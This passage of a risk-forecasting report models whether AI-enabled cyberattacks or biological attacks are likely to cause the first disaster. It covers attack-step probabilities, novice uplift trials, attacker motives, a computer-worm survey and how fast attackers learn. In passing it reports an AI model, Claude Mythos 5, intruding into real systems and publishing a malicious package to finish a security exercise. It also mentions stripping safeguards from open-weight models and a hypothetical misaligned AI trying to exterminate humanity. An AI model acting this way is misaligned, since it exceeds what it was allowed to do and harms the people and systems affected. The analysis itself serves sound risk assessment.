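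Forecasters can't learn how strongly the domains depend on each other just by recording which kind of disaster happens first and when. *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) proved this using the example of laboratory animals exposed to several possible causes of death. Each animal has a time at which each cause would have killed it, but the researcher sees only the earliest time and its cause. Whatever pattern of times and causes the researcher records, a model with independent risks can fit it perfectly, even if the risks are closely linked.

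The resulting errors can be large. In one of Tsiatis's examples, an animal exposed to only one of two risks has a 61% chance of surviving to age five (in arbitrary units). A researcher who observed animals exposed to both risks and wrongly assumed the risks were independent would estimate that chance at 17%.

For AI, this matters most when estimating what would happen if one danger went away. If perfect defenses removed cyberattack from the four-domain example, the remaining rates would add up to 0.065 and the median wait would rise from 5.5 years to 10.7. The 10.7-year figure assumes that the domains are independent. If rapid AI progress tends to bring all kinds of disaster forward together, the wait would be shorter, because when a cyberattack would have come early, another disaster would have come early too.

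Statisticians have found ways around the problem, but these methods need more information than first events provide. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which data on variables that influence the risks can solve the problem. *Refutable Exclusion Restrictions in Competing Risks with Categorical Covariates* (2026) recovers the dependence by assuming that some variables affect one risk and not another, which nobody can verify by direct observation. Both methods also need many recorded cases, but the first AI disaster at a given threshold will happen only once. Forecasters therefore have to judge the dependence from its causes, such as attackers in different domains using the same models or one safeguard protecting against several kinds of harm.

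## Barriers to entry

AI lowers some barriers to entry far more than others. A chatbot can explain a technique or correct code, but it can't give anyone a laboratory, a controlled material or the trust of a criminal gang. This is a large part of why forecasters usually expect a disastrous cyberattack before a disastrous biological attack.

### What an attacker needs

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (James Zhang, 2026) describes potential attackers by six attributes, each with four or five tiers. The attributes are drawn from earlier research on terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity.

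| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI models) | Types prompts into an existing interface | Does things with AI that the field thought impossible |
| Prior domain knowledge | Knows nothing relevant | Has intuitive mastery of the subject |
| Organizational capacity | One person or a small cluster does everything | A lasting institution |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large facilities that run for long periods |
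| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | $10 million or more |
| Time horizon | Less than a day | Six months or more |

An attacker can rank high on one attribute and low on another. In one of Zhang's examples, a small cell of extremists has little money or equipment but a lot of knowledge and patience.

The first two attributes are mostly information, so AI can supply them directly. Equipment and money are physical barriers and organization is largely a social one, so AI affects them less directly. For example, an agent that does the work of several programmers reduces the need for a team, and faster work reduces the time an attacker must commit. Hands-on skill falls in between, because instructions help but a person also has to practice.

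### A chain in which every step must succeed

Most attacks need several things to go right in a row. Anterola and colleagues therefore calculate the chance of success as a product:

chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the chance of completing a step, given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones. If an attack has six steps and each has a 50% chance, the whole attack succeeds 1.6% of the time. If two of the steps are informational and AI raises each of them to 90%, the attack's chance of success rises to 5.1%, about three times as high. If AI raised all six steps to 90%, it would be 53%, or 34 times as high.

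| Steps raised from 50% to 90% | Chance that all six succeed | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | |
| Two | 5.1% | 3.2 times |
| Four | 16.4% | 10.5 times |
| Six | 53.1% | 34 times |

Raising one step's chance of success from 50% to 90% multiplies the overall chance of success by 1.8, so the last few steps to improve add the most percentage points. Even if AI made both informational steps certain to succeed, the overall chance could not exceed 6.25% while the four physical steps each stayed at 50%. One very hard step can matter more than all the rest. With five steps at 90% and one at 1%, the overall chance is only 0.6%.

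These differences can change which domain is likely to cause harm first. In the invented four-domain example, biological attack had a 4% chance of causing the first disaster. If AI improved two of six steps in this way and the other domains' rates stayed fixed, that chance would rise to about 12%. If it improved all six, the chance would be about 59%, making biological attack the most likely first disaster.

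Multiplying the probabilities of overcoming each barrier underestimates an attacker's chance of success when the attacker has a choice of routes. Anterola and colleagues give the example of a hacker who can enter a network either by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw. If each route independently has a 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 75%. The calculation also covers only a single attempt, and an attacker who can easily retry may succeed even if each attempt is unlikely to work.

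### Why cyberattack usually ranks ahead of biological attack

Nearly every step of a cyberattack takes place on a computer, where an AI system can give advice or do the work itself. Some steps of a biological attack also take place on a computer, and GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that AI agents can increasingly carry out some biological design work on their own. But someone still has to obtain materials and work with them in a laboratory. The same improvement in AI therefore helps with more of the steps in a typical cyberattack than in a biological attack.

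In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the six-step method described earlier to nine kinds of cyberattack. They estimated that the best AI available in late 2025 increased expected harm in seven of them. The largest increase was for an amateur who tricks companies into paying false invoices, a crime they assumed one person could commit with a budget of up to $1,000. The researchers call their numbers illustrative. Most came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulating cybersecurity experts. Human experts who estimated one of the nine scenarios expected a much larger increase in harm than the simulated experts did.

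That scenario was a ransomware attack on a small company. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Some gangs supply the software to "affiliates", who carry out the attacks. In a workshop with the nine human experts, some argued that the hardest part of becoming an affiliate is getting a gang to accept you, rather than anything technical. LockBit, one of the best-known gangs, asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could work without a gang by using old, freely available ransomware code. The counterargument was that victims pay when they believe the threat, and they are more likely to believe one from a known name.

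Some of the simulated experts similarly thought that a new group would still need about $1 million in resources, criminal contacts and a willingness to take risks, however much AI improved its technical skill. In the resulting model, more attackers nevertheless target small companies as AI improves, though hardly more target large ones. Deposits and reputation are therefore real barriers, but only to people who want to be paid, since someone who wants to shut down a hospital doesn't need a reputation for honoring ransom agreements.

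An amateur could carry out the false-invoice scenario, but the two scenarios in which attackers cut off electricity assume attackers with the abilities of the world's leading state hacking organizations. The barriers to cyberattack are therefore most clearly low for crimes that do far less harm than most thresholds for a disaster. The simulated experts thought that AI in late 2025 could not meaningfully help with the sophisticated steps of attacking a large power company, but that a model able to solve every task in the benchmarks probably could. Claude Mythos 5's intrusion into real systems suggests that newer models can perform at least some steps of a serious attack without expert guidance.

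Laboratory automation and DNA synthesis services could narrow the gap between the two domains. CeSIA's *Misuse Risks* describes "cloud laboratories", where robots run experiments from instructions sent over the internet, and benchtop machines that produce custom DNA. An order or a set of instructions, which AI can help write, can then replace some laboratory skill and equipment. In the six-step example, if AI could help with two of the physical steps, the chance of success would rise from 5.1% to 16.4%.

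It is uncertain how soon laboratory work could be fully automated. GovAI describes early examples in which AI directs experiments while people do the physical work, and treats full automation as a future possibility. Paying a service provider to carry out a laboratory step doesn't necessarily make it easier for a malicious customer, because the provider can refuse a suspicious order. However, Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points to gaps in the screening of DNA orders.

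### Trials with novices

The best evidence on how much AI lowers the barrier to entry in biology comes from trials that compare novices using AI with novices using only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks, from June to August 2025, to work on five tasks. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence that resembled producing a virus, although participants used a harmless stand-in.

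The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Both groups received safety training but no other instruction in laboratory technique. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests.

AI made no measurable difference to the main result. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, against five (6.6%) in the internet group. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in keeping cells alive and growing, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. At 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group had got that far.

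So few people in either group finished that the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range, 0.74 to 2.62, includes both a modest reduction in the chance of success and more than a doubling. Doubling the chance of success at every step of a long process would matter a great deal, so the lack of a significant difference is only limited reassurance.

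The result was still a surprise. Experts and superforecasters had predicted that AI would more than double the share of novices who finished the core sequence, from 12% in the internet group to 27% in the AI group. They overestimated how well novices would do even without AI. Forecasts of an early AI-assisted biological attack could be too high for the same reason, at least for attacks by novices.

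Computer-based tasks produced a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and others (2026), compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The AI models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices didn't make full use of the models' abilities.

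The two studies are consistent with the distinction between informational and physical barriers, but they don't test it cleanly because their problems, participants and measures of success differed. They do show that a model's test score is a poor guide to what a person could do with its help in a laboratory. The AI evaluation organization METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Most participants in the Active Site trial failed even though they could use o3.

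### Will hands-on skill and materials keep the barrier high?

Many people who doubt that AI will soon enable a biological attack point to tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from practice and is difficult to write down. The Active Site trial supports them. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and materials supplied by the organizers, whereas a real attacker would have to find both and combine the separate steps into one project. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because technique is easier to learn by watching.

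*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) replies that the term "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. It estimates that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. It argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the basic skills. The trial gives this argument some support. More than half of the internet group grew cells successfully, a task the organizers had expected to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge. But growing cells was only one part of the sequence, and about 95% of the AI group did not finish the rest.

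Another reply is that the AI models, rather than participants' lack of laboratory skill, caused many of the failures. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined participants' notebooks and AI conversations for one task, assembling DNA. Participants first had to choose an approach, which they could do entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 12 succeeded. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 as choosing correctly, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used an approach that could have worked, and 41% of those 29 succeeded.

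If better advice had led 90% of the 60 people to a workable approach and 41% of those had then succeeded, about 22 people would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the others would have failed anyway. They also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, which is good reason to expect a larger effect in a repeat of the trial with current models, but doesn't show how large.

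Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined person can acquire difficult practical skills, though his were in chemistry rather than virology, and one success gives little indication of how many others tried and failed.

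None of these replies removes the materials barrier, which the trial did not test. Improved laboratory skill might therefore increase the chance of a disaster by less than it increases success in a trial. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

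The argument that tacit skill is a barrier applies mainly to novices. CeSIA cites an estimate that about 30,000 people worldwide had the skills to follow basic virus assembly protocols in 2022. These people already have much of the hands-on skill that novices lack, so AI could help them with what remains. GovAI expects AI agents to let experts test many more designs. A trial of novices can't measure how much AI helps trained people, and a small improvement for a trained person could matter more than a large one for someone who would still fail.

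### Safeguards and open-weight release

Getting access to a capable model is itself a barrier, and its height depends on how the developer releases the model. Anterola and colleagues represent this with a multiplier on the harm that AI adds, set at 1 for a model available to the public through the developer's own service. Restricting access to approved users lowers the multiplier below 1, and releasing the model's weights can raise it above 1, because users can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. They describe the evidence on how well release conditions work as the weakest part of their cyber estimate.

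Safeguards don't always stop novices from getting useful information. In the computer-based biology study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused, despite the models' safeguards. However, they were answering test problems, and a provider might have noticed someone working toward an actual attack. Gounder describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic was able to block them because the model ran on its service.

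The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor for misuse, cut off users who misuse it, or recall the model after a mistake. Modifying a model's weights takes some expertise, which Zhang's taxonomy places in the second-highest tier of technical sophistication. But one skilled person can do it and share the modified model with people who lack that skill.

How much this lowers the barrier depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. In August 2025, OpenAI found that its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. Since o3 was available in the Active Site trial, the trial roughly suggests that a novice could not have done much with a downloadable model of that time. But the models that avoid some of the trial's mistakes date from 2026. James Zhang cites an estimate that open-weight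 models are six months to a year behind the best closed ones. If that lag continues, novices could have advice comparable to that of the 2026 models, without any provider's safeguards, by 2027.

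## The number of people and groups who want to cause harm

A low barrier to entry leads to harm only if someone wants to get past it. Many thousands of people commit fraud or break into computers, but very few have tried to kill large numbers of people with a pathogen. That gives forecasters a second reason to expect a disastrous cyberattack before a disastrous biological one. This reason is weaker than it first appears, because most hackers don't want to cause a disaster, and one determined group could be enough for a biological attack.

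### Profit, espionage and war

Fraud brings in money, and a criminal who gets away with it can do it again. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 860,000 complaints in 2024, and victims reported losses of $16.6 billion. Complaints are a poor guide to the number of criminals, since one gang can have thousands of victims and many victims never report the crime. Ransomware groups can be counted more directly, and the security company Cyberint identified 95 active ones in 2024, up from 68 in 2023.

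The GovAI study *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) points out that states largely tolerate spying by other states but not destructive attacks. War weakens the restraint on destructive attacks and gives armed forces a reason to kill people deliberately, so the military domain has actors who intend harm, though only a few.

Most of these actors have good reasons to avoid causing a disaster. An extortionist needs a victim who can still pay, and a gang that causes an international incident may lose the protection of its home government. Russia rarely prosecutes cybercriminals, but it arrested members of the DarkSide group after their attack on the Colonial Pipeline led to a dispute with the United States. The Ukrainian gang behind the Conficker worm, which infected about 10 million computers from 2008 onward, never used them for a significant attack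 because the worm had attracted so much attention.

Attackers can do far more damage than they want to. Russia meant its 2017 NotPetya attack to damage only Ukraine, but the malware spread through companies with Ukrainian offices, including the shipping company Maersk, and hit Russian businesses too. Forecasters therefore need to count the people who would risk a disaster as well as those who want one. The group willing to take that risk is larger for cyberattacks than for any other kind of misuse.

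### People who want mass death

Derrick Tin and colleagues (2022) found 33 attacks with biological agents in the Global Terrorism Database for 1970 to 2019, which together killed nine people. In the best-known chemical attack by a private group, the cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 14 people and injuring hundreds.

Thirty-three attacks in 50 years is about two every three years. It's hard to tell from this how many people want to carry out such an attack, because those who lack the ability may expect to fail and never try.

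In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the ability and the motive to kill many people seldom occur in the same person. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined personality and a promising career, and so has a lot to lose. A "disturbed loner" who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the skill and discipline. Exceptions include Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years as the Unabomber, and Bruce Ivins, the biodefense researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. Amodei fears that AI will give the loner the abilities of a virologist.

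An example with mostly invented numbers shows why the correlation matters. CeSIA estimates that 30,000 people have basic virus assembly skills. Suppose that in any year one in 10 million trained people would release a contagious pathogen if able to, compared with one in a million untrained people. The expected number of people both willing and able would then be 0.003. If AI gave the same ability to 30 million untrained people, that number would rise to about 30. The number of able people would have grown a thousandfold, but the expected number who are also willing would have grown ten thousandfold, because untrained people are ten times as likely to have the motive.

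### How much protection is left if ability spreads

Nobody knows how common such motives are, and the historical record provides little evidence. Suppose 30,000 people had the skills to release a contagious pathogen for ten years and none of them did. Zero attacks in 300,000 person-years would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one in 100,000 per year. If 30 million people had the skills, that rate would mean 300 willing people every year. The same record would also be compatible with a rate so low that there would be none.

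Shootings show that some people want to kill strangers, but a person who wants to kill a dozen people face to face may not want to kill a million people they never see. Amodei raises this objection himself and calls it the best one he knows. A biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and doesn't fit the military fantasies of many violent people. It could also take months of work even with an AI explaining every step, and most disturbed people may not have the patience for that. If only one in 100 willing people would persist to the end, the expected number in the example falls from 30 to 0.3.

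Amodei replies that this is flimsy protection. Ideological terrorists can be very patient, as the September 11 hijackers were, and the motive has to appear only once. Motives also change without any change in technology. He notes that serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s and that mass shootings later became more common, apparently because murderers copy one another. One successful biological attack might similarly inspire others.

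Aum Shinrikyo is the clearest evidence that a group can have motive, money and training at the same time. Seiichi Endo, a senior member who had studied virology at Kyoto University, tried to produce anthrax and Ebola for the cult but failed. The case shows that a group with the motive was willing to put in the work, but also that having a trained member was not enough to succeed.

Studies of known terrorists can't settle whether ability and motive are negatively correlated, as Amodei argues, because they leave out the people who wanted to attack and never managed to. Alan Krueger and Jitka Malečková (2003) compared 129 dead Hezbollah fighters with the Lebanese population and found that 47% of the fighters had at least some secondary education, against 38% of the population. This seems to count against Amodei, but he accepts that many terrorists are relatively well educated and attributes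 this to selection. If an attack is difficult, those who succeed will be able people, even if most people with the motive are not. Organizations may also choose their more capable volunteers. Secondary schooling also falls far short of the skill needed to grow a virus.

Even Amodei would bet against an attack happening as soon as many people could carry one out. He thinks the serious risk builds up over a few years and across millions of people. Cybercriminals, by contrast, have a reason to use a new capability immediately, so two domains could produce their first disasters years apart even if attacks in both became possible in the same month.

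### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom generalized this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments have limited power to prevent crimes, no authority can reliably enforce global cooperation, and people have widely varying motives. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

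His main illustration is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and a battery. The arithmetic behind it is simple. If N people are able to cause a disaster and each independently has a chance q of trying in a given year, then

chance that at least one tries = 1 − (1 − q)^N

If each person with the ability to cause harm has a one-in-a-million chance (q) of wanting to, the chance that at least one of them does is 3% for 30,000 people, 63% for a million and above 99.99% for 10 million. A large enough group is therefore likely to include someone who wants to cause harm, even if almost all of its members are harmless.

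The hypothesis helps explain why an actor's size matters differently for different harms, though it doesn't establish that such a technology exists or that AI will produce one. Amodei worries most about large actors when the danger is someone seizing power, because that requires overcoming everyone else. He worries more about small actors when the danger is destruction, because there are so many of them and defending against an attack can be harder than carrying it out.

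### GovAI's study of computer worms

Halstead and Righetti tried to measure willingness in one part of the cyber domain. A worm is malicious software that spreads from computer to computer by itself, and they studied worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. They divided potential attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states, and used three quantities:

- Capability is the chance that a randomly chosen member of the class could launch such a worm within a year.
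- Willingness is the chance that at least one member of the class would do so if able.
- Damage is the economic cost of an attack.

Each class's chance of attacking, p, is its capability multiplied by its willingness. The chance of at least one attack is 1 minus the product of (1 − p) across all classes. Multiplying that chance by the damage gives the expected harm from the first attack. Halstead and Righetti model only the first attack because it could change the risk of later ones.

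Most of the evidence on people's willingness to cause harm comes from an earlier period. A dataset by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer lists 17 major worm attacks between 1998 and 2023, of which 13 happened from 1999 to 2004. Lone hackers were definitely or probably behind eight of those 13. One of these worms, ILOVEYOU, infected about 50 million computers in 2000 and took one person roughly two weeks to write. Some of the people who wrote these worms seem to have wanted to cause wide disruption or show off their skill. Better security then put such attacks out of reach for most individuals.

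This history shows that hobbyists will release a worm when doing so is easy, but it is weaker evidence that they would destroy data. Only four of the 17 worms destroyed data, and states created two of those. Hackers' motives may also have changed in 20 years, because a skilled person can now earn far more from ransomware. Halstead and Righetti distrust the dataset's damage estimates, some of which differ by orders of magnitude for the same attack, but they think the decline in attacks is real.

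### The leak of 2017

In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One of them, EternalBlue, was what Halstead and Righetti call an elite exploit. It let an attacker take full control of a computer remotely, without the user doing anything, and it worked on a very large number of machines. NSA analysts had reportedly spent almost a year developing it.

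Two worms using EternalBlue appeared within three months. North Korea released WannaCry on May 12, apparently to raise money. The worm encrypted files on about 230,000 computers in the seven hours before a researcher found an accidental "kill switch" in its code. Russia released NotPetya on June 27. Halstead and Righetti estimate the damage at roughly $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya, and think a worse version of either could have cost about $100 billion.

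The leak of the NSA tools can be treated as a natural experiment. The dataset contains no other major worm attack after 2008, so the two attacks suggest that willing actors already existed but had lacked a suitable exploit, or had been unwilling to use up a secret one. The result is less clear for individuals. The tools were free to everyone, yet no lone hacker used them for a major destructive worm. An unidentified developer did release a worm called EternalRocks, which used seven of the tools, but it had no destructive payload and its creator shut it down after press attention. Amateurs may have been unable to finish a worm before most computers had the security update, or fewer of them may have wanted to release one than the early 2000s would suggest. The evidence from the leak is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

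### What the survey found

Halstead and Righetti also worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and superforecasters. Eight experts and 13 superforecasters took part in July and August 2025, though two of the experts answered a shorter version. A second wave in December and January had 17 respondents, only four of them experts. The researchers recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report, so the experts' medians could easily be different in another sample.

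The table gives the median estimates of willingness from the second wave, alongside Halstead and Righetti's own estimates. The numbers of actors are rough estimates based on the survey.

| Class of attacker | Number of actors | Authors | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hackers | About 1 million | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Individual professionals | 10,000 to 100,000 | 85% | 85% | 99% |
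| Teams of about ten, such as criminal gangs | 100 to 1,000 | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 10 to 50 | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| The most capable states | About 5 | 3% | 35% | 5% |

Hobbyists rank first because there are so many of them, not because a typical hobbyist is dangerous. If a million people act independently, and each has only about a 1 in 220,000 chance of being willing to cause harm, there is a 99% chance that at least one is willing. The paper's 3% estimate for the most capable states works out to 0.6% per state, more than 1,000 times the rate for a hobbyist.

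Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that modeling the number of actors separately might have been better. Multiplying capability by willingness assumes that either everyone in a class is capable or nobody is. Suppose instead that AI enabled exactly a quarter of individual professionals to launch a worm. Their method would multiply 25% by the 85% chance that at least one professional is willing, giving a 21% chance of an attack. But a quarter of a large group is still many people, and the chance that at least one of them is willing is about 38%.

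The three sets of estimates differ most over gangs and states. Halstead and Righetti think gangs would be deterred by the attention a worm would bring, and that North Korea has learned that targeted theft pays better. WannaCry's bitcoin addresses received only about $250,000, whereas North Korean hackers stole up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange in a single later attack. The experts put the most capable states at 35% and think those states are almost certainly capable of an attack. Together, these estimates imply an attack about every three years, or five or six between 2009 and 2025, but there was only one, NotPetya. States could be more willing now, but the 35% figure deserves little weight because it comes from only four experts.

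This disagreement affects the estimate of today's risk more than the estimate of the risk AI adds. The most capable states can already build such worms, so AI can hardly increase their chance of success. For hobbyists and individual professionals, willingness is close to certain on these estimates and ability is close to zero, so almost any gain in ability increases the risk.

To measure that increase, the first wave of the survey asked respondents to imagine that an open-weight AI model with no safeguards enabled 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop elite exploits within three months. The median expert's probability of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 rose from about 12% to 41%, and the median superforecaster's rose from about 5% to 15%. The median superforecaster's initial estimate is closer to the historical rate of one attack of that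 size in 17 years, or about 6% a year.

Total expected damage for the year rose from $15 billion to $67 billion for the median expert and from $10 billion to $33 billion for the median superforecaster. Halstead and Righetti find the starting figures implausibly high, because past worms imply only about $1 billion a year. Using their own model, they estimate that the new capability would add $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage from the first attack. The tripling is probably more reliable than any of the dollar amounts, though it too is based on about 20 people's judgment of a hypothetical scenario.

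Halstead and Righetti give the experts' median date for AI reaching this capability as 2031 in one place and 2032 in another, and the superforecasters' as 2029 and 2030. Halstead and Righetti now think these dates look too late. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts. A few months later, Claude Mythos produced 181. The study's condition had not been met when they wrote, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was publicly available, but they couldn't rule out that such a version would meet it.

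The study may also understate the danger because it focuses on elite exploits and leaves out worms that change their own code as they spread. Scientific American has since reported on an AI-driven worm, built in an isolated virtual environment, that can learn and doesn't depend on a single weakness. If worms like this work outside the laboratory, hobbyists might not need an elite exploit.

### Harm without a motivated person

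Accidents can happen without anyone intending harm, so a shortage of malicious people does not delay them. Bostrom includes such cases in his hypothesis, such as a technology with a hidden danger that surprises its inventors. This is one reason infrastructure errors can rank beside cyberattacks in the LEAP forecast even though hardly anyone wants them.

A misaligned AI would have its own aim, which need not resemble human malice. Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package to complete a security exercise. Amodei imagines a far more capable model that tries to exterminate humanity because it concludes that it is playing a video game and has to defeat the other players.

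Bostrom's arithmetic is a poor guide to how often this would happen, because a million copies of one model may all behave the same way, unlike a million hackers.

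## How quickly attackers and defenders learn from failed attempts

Someone with the motive and means to cause harm may still fail at first. Whether they eventually succeed depends partly on how much time and money each attempt takes and how soon the result is clear. Hackers can often run an attack in minutes and see immediately whether it worked. In biology, a round of lab work takes weeks, and it is often unclear why an attempt failed.

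AI's effect on the number of attempts is hard to estimate. Murray and colleagues found that their cybersecurity experts disagreed much more about how AI would change quantities, including attempts per attacker per year, than about how it would change probabilities. Part of this difference is unavoidable because a probability, unlike a number of attempts, can't exceed 100%.

### The arithmetic of trying again

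If each attempt independently has a chance p of success, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A hacker who tries once a week makes about 50 attempts in a year, while someone who needs six months for each attempt makes two. If every attempt has a 5% chance of success, the hacker has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once that year and the slower attacker has a 10% chance.

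The formula assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failure. If each failure raises the next attempt's chance of success by one percentage point, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 63% instead of 40%. But attackers improve this way only if they find out why the last attempt failed.

Failure can also end the series of attempts, because the attacker may be caught. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and each failure carries a 10% risk of capture, then each attempt has a 9.5% chance of ending in capture and an 85.5% chance of leaving the attacker free to try again. These odds are the same on every attempt, so even an attacker who never gives up has only a 5 ÷ (5 + 9.5) chance of ever succeeding, or about 34%. The chance is lower for an attacker who plans a limited number of attempts.

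| Attempts planned | No risk of capture | 1% risk per failure | 10% risk per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| 10 | 40% | 39% | 27% |
| 50 | 92% | 80% | 34% |
| No limit | 100% | 84% | 34% |

Failed attacks that defenders can see delay harm in a domain, especially where attackers need many tries. Hackers can avoid much of the risk of alerting defenders by practicing on their own copy of a program. Some attacks that could cause a disaster are harder to practice this way. A power company's control system, for example, is difficult to copy, and a secret exploit loses much of its value once defenders have seen it in use. Forecasters who use ordinary cybercrime to estimate how quickly attackers learn may overestimate that speed for disastrous cyberattacks.

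### Aum Shinrikyo's biological program

The biological weapons program of Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the 1995 subway attack, shows how little a group can learn from failure. Between 1990 and 1993 the cult repeatedly released material that it hoped would kill many people, but these releases are not known to have harmed anyone. Much of the detailed account comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), which draws on interviews and correspondence with the cult's former leaders.

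Aum Shinrikyo could learn almost nothing from the absence of casualties in its biological attacks, because many different faults would have produced the same result. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, thinks the cult most likely never obtained a dangerous organism or toxin, and that several later stages would probably have failed too. If the cult had corrected only one of these faults, it would still have seen no casualties and might have concluded the correction was a mistake. Even with interviews, the causes remain somewhat unclear.

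The cult was also bad at using the feedback it had. It went ahead with its first releases even though its own tests had shown no effect. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, eventually decided American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into wasting their time. A more careful group might have learned faster, so one eccentric cult is weak evidence of how long others would take.

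The authorities learned as little as the cult did. They didn't notice the 1990 releases. In 1993 neighbors complained about a foul smell and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Each failure therefore carried almost no risk of capture, and Bleek reports that the lack of consequences emboldened the group. The arrest of three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase did interrupt the program. The cult took it as a sign of a coming raid, dismantled its weapons facilities and didn't resume the biological work until 1992.

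As the biological program kept failing, the cult turned to chemical weapons. Richard Danzig, who led the research on the cult, said at the launch of the resulting report that growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel, whereas a trained person can follow a recipe for a chemical agent (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). A determined group that gets slow feedback in one domain can therefore switch to another.

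AI can't make organisms grow faster, but it might help an attacker work out why an attempt failed, which Aum Shinrikyo never managed to do. If models diagnose real failures as well as they answer written troubleshooting questions, AI would help more over a long series of attempts than an eight-week trial with novices can show. Defenders would then have less time between a group's first failure and its first success.

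### The race to exploit and patch software flaws

When software companies learn of a serious flaw, they publish an update, called a patch, to fix it. Attackers can then study the flaw and write an exploit, while every organization that uses the software has to install the patch.

The security company CrowdStrike found that attackers began using one flaw 35 minutes after someone published demonstration code for it. *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds* (Cerrudo, 2026) reports that, among flaws with such code that CrowdStrike had seen attackers exploit, 91% were used within 48 hours. *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes* (Lagonsin, 2026) gives the same percentage for flaws with such code, without limiting it to exploited flaws. Cerrudo's narrower wording excludes flaws that attackers ignored, so the figure measures how soon attacks start when they happen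 at all.

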